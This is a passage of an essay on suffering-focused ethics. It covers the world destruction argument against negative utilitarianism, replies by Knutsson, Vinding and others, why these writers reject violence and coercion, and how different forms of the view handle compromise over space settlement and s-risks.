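Choosing tactful words is usually harmless. Vinding writes about "animal products" because blunter words would put some people off, though he admits in a footnote that he considers the phrase a grotesque euphemism. His readers still know what he is asking them to give up. But a campaign that described a permanent ban on space settlement as a "safety review" would hide what it was asking people to support.

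Even an honest trade can damage a reputation. Vinding warns that onlookers may think someone who trades on moral questions would sell out their principles, and may then be less willing to cooperate with that person. Publicly explaining why a deal is the best available for the victims could help, but some supporters will probably still see it as a betrayal.

### The world destruction argument

Single-mindedness raises the opposite worry, that people who care only about suffering might do anything to end it. Philosophers often express this as an objection to strong negative utilitarianism. If someone could painlessly kill every sentient being, nobody would be left to suffer, so the theory implies that the killing would be right. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made this argument in 1955 against his own moral theory, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. In one variation,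 the world is already a paradise except for some brief, mild suffering, and the theory still implies that someone should kill everyone in it.

The destruction argument makes negative utilitarians look dangerous as well as mistaken. Ord writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means". Hurka's toothache example, by contrast, concerns which world to create, and nobody has to die in it.

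Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional, or classical, utilitarianism has a similar problem. Suppose humanity's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, a total of 60. Someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings who would have 200 units of happiness and 130 of suffering, a total of 70. If these are the only options, traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be wrong, because suffering would rise from 40 to 130. Philosophers have barely mentioned this kind of replacement since Dale Jamieson described it in 1984, but they still cite the argument against negative utilitarianism.

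Knutsson finds killing to make room for happier beings, which traditional utilitarianism recommends, harder to excuse than killing to prevent something worse. People seldom accept the first reason for killing, but they often accept the second, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder others.

A utilitarian of either kind could answer that killing everyone would never be the best choice in practice. If only humans died, for example, more wild animals might suffer. Knutsson thinks this answer works about equally well for both theories. Utilitarians could also say that people do more good by following ordinary rules against killing than by calculating consequences. Knutsson rejects this defence for both, because the killing would still be right by the theory's own standard whenever it had the best results, and because it might be best for at least one powerful person, such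 as a president, to be prepared to do it.

Knutsson's reply makes the destruction argument a poor reason to choose traditional over negative utilitarianism. It doesn't make either theory acceptable, and someone who believes killing innocent people is wrong in itself can reject both. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has since granted that many common objections apply to both theories, but has offered new ones that he thinks apply only to negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that traditional utilitarianism faces similar but worse objections. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) instead bases negative utilitarianism on needs, so that it doesn't imply a duty to end all sentient life.

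### Why suffering-focused writers reject violence and coercion

Vinding accepts part of the objection. On the more specific views he defends, it would be right in theory to press a button that ended all sentient life, if the only alternative were for life and its extreme suffering to continue. He doubts that this is absurd, and asks whether his critics would press a button to create a world with so much torture in it.

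In practice, Vinding thinks there are overwhelming reasons not to try. An attempt would probably backfire and leave a less stable world with less cooperation and less concern for suffering. A crueller species or civilisation might also settle space in humanity's place. He suspects that a common bias makes the idea of ending all suffering on Earth too attractive. People are more eager to help 10 individuals out of 20 than 10 out of 100, so they may undervalue preventing a small fraction of a far larger disaster.

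The case against coercion is similar. *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* (Ajantaival, 2021) assumes for the sake of argument that only suffering matters, but still defends a general respect for personal autonomy, because people can suffer greatly when others restrict their choices and tend to resist force. Powerful people who claim to know better have also often caused mass suffering. Ajantaival therefore recommends preventing specific harmful acts while leaving people otherwise free. A law against torturing digital minds would fit this advice much better than an attempt to seize control of every space programme.

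All these reasons depend on predictions, so someone who was sure their plan would work might ignore them. Vinding recommends that even people who want only to minimise suffering adopt a strict rule against trying to destroy the world. Such a rule would make them safer to live with, but someone who follows it only because it usually has good results might abandon it when the stakes seem high enough, just as they might break a promise.

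### How the form of the view matters

People with suffering-focused views can disagree about both compromise and force. For example, suppose a deal would permit a settlement with a trillion happy lives and 1,000 lives of torture. Without the deal, the settlers would leave with no safeguards and cause 10,000 lives of torture, unless their opponents stopped them.

On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering. Someone with this view compares the 1,000 tortured lives they expect if they sign with the number they expect if they refuse. If the chance of stopping the settlers is 5%, refusing leads to 9,500 tortured lives on average, so they should sign. They should refuse only if the chance is above 90%. A lexical view therefore doesn't rule out compromise, but the trillion happy lives have no effect on the decision, which could make such a person an unreliable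 partner if stopping the settlers later became easy.

Someone who gives suffering a large but finite weight could welcome the settlement. If one life of torture cancels out a million happy lives, 1,000 such lives of torture cancel out a billion, which is a thousandth of the happy lives in the settlement. This person should sign even if they were certain they could stop the settlers.

Pluralists are strongly concerned about suffering but also recognize other duties. In *Suffering and Moral Responsibility*, Mayerfeld (1999) defends a duty to relieve suffering that other duties can sometimes override. According to Vinding, Mayerfeld believes that no amount of bliss could justify allowing the lifelong torture of one being, but is sure that it would be wrong to seek even a painless end to sentient life. The philosopher Clark Wolf argues that a duty not to kill could also override the duty to relieve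 suffering, and that policymakers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living. Vinding also quotes Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, who compares ending suffering by destroying the world to curing cancer by killing the patients.

These duties protect other people from single-minded efforts to reduce suffering, but they can also make compromise harder. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Many roads lead to prioritizing suffering reduction* notes that international law treats protection from severe harm such as torture as an absolute right. Someone who believes that nobody may ever authorise torture might refuse to sign a permit for 1,000 cases, even if refusing led to 9,500 cases. The wording of a compromise could also matter a lot to them. They might accept a treaty that bans the most harmful practices without mentioning the rest, but reject one that explicitly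 permits the rest.

On a virtue-based view, people should respond to suffering as a good person would. Vinding imagines a general who could stop soldiers from torturing people but has no idea what the long-term consequences would be. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. Vinding thinks such a view can also support efforts to help as many victims as possible, for example by saving 1,000 chickens instead of 10 from being boiled alive. Knutsson describes his moral view as a focus on reducing severe suffering and behaving well, with little theory behind it.

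This approach gives no formula for deciding whether to sign the settlement deal. A compassionate person might sign it to spare thousands of victims, or might be unable to bring themselves to do so. If they did sign, honesty would require them to keep their promise, and compassion would stop them from treating the harm to the remaining 1,000 as acceptable.

### Weighing suffering against extinction and missing happiness

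Knutsson's 2025 paper on risks and disasters also doesn't rely on a general theory. It builds on the objection to risking someone's extreme suffering, without their consent, for another person's benefit. It may be right to drive a little less carefully than usual to get an injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but it would be wrong to do so only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. The risk is even harder to justify if the person who decides to take it is also the one who benefits.

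Knutsson thinks large-scale space settlement could have all these features. Future victims can't consent. The people who would be happy if things went well are probably not the ones who would suffer if things went badly, because such different futures would contain different individuals. Some people who promote settlement may also want to feel part of something grand. Knutsson argues that if they value civilisation's achievements above what is good for any individual, this is like accepting misery and death for the sake of national glory.

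He doesn't consider the absence of happy beings a disaster, since nothing bad exists or happens on a lifeless planet. He treats extinction through mass death like any other mass death, apart from some of its indirect effects. Ten billion deaths are worse than ten million because more individuals die, but the end of the species isn't a further moral concern. He thinks a group is acting partly selfishly if it ensures its own survival by exposing later generations to terrible risks.

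Knutsson expects the main objection to work on s-risks to be that the effort could achieve something more important. Some might say, for instance, that it neglects those who are suffering now. He still favors a strong focus on s-risks, but thinks present suffering should also get significant resources. Relieving an older person's joint pain, for example, helps someone immediately and seems to create little risk for anyone else. One of his proposals, helping the victims of wars of aggression to recover and defend themselves, would relieve suffering now and might discourage the kind of conflict that could lead to an s-risk.

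Many settlers would reject Knutsson's description of what is at stake. They believe that a happy life is good for the person who lives it, and that a universe without such lives would be a tragic loss. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, although he says his analysis doesn't simply apply that doubt. Consent is also a problem for his side, because people alive today haven't agreed to give up humanity's future in space, and a successful campaign against settlement would make that choice for them. He could reply that losing a hope is far less bad than being tortured. This reply is strongest against settlers who refuse even easy safeguards, since they would be exposing others to torture to avoid a small loss of their own.
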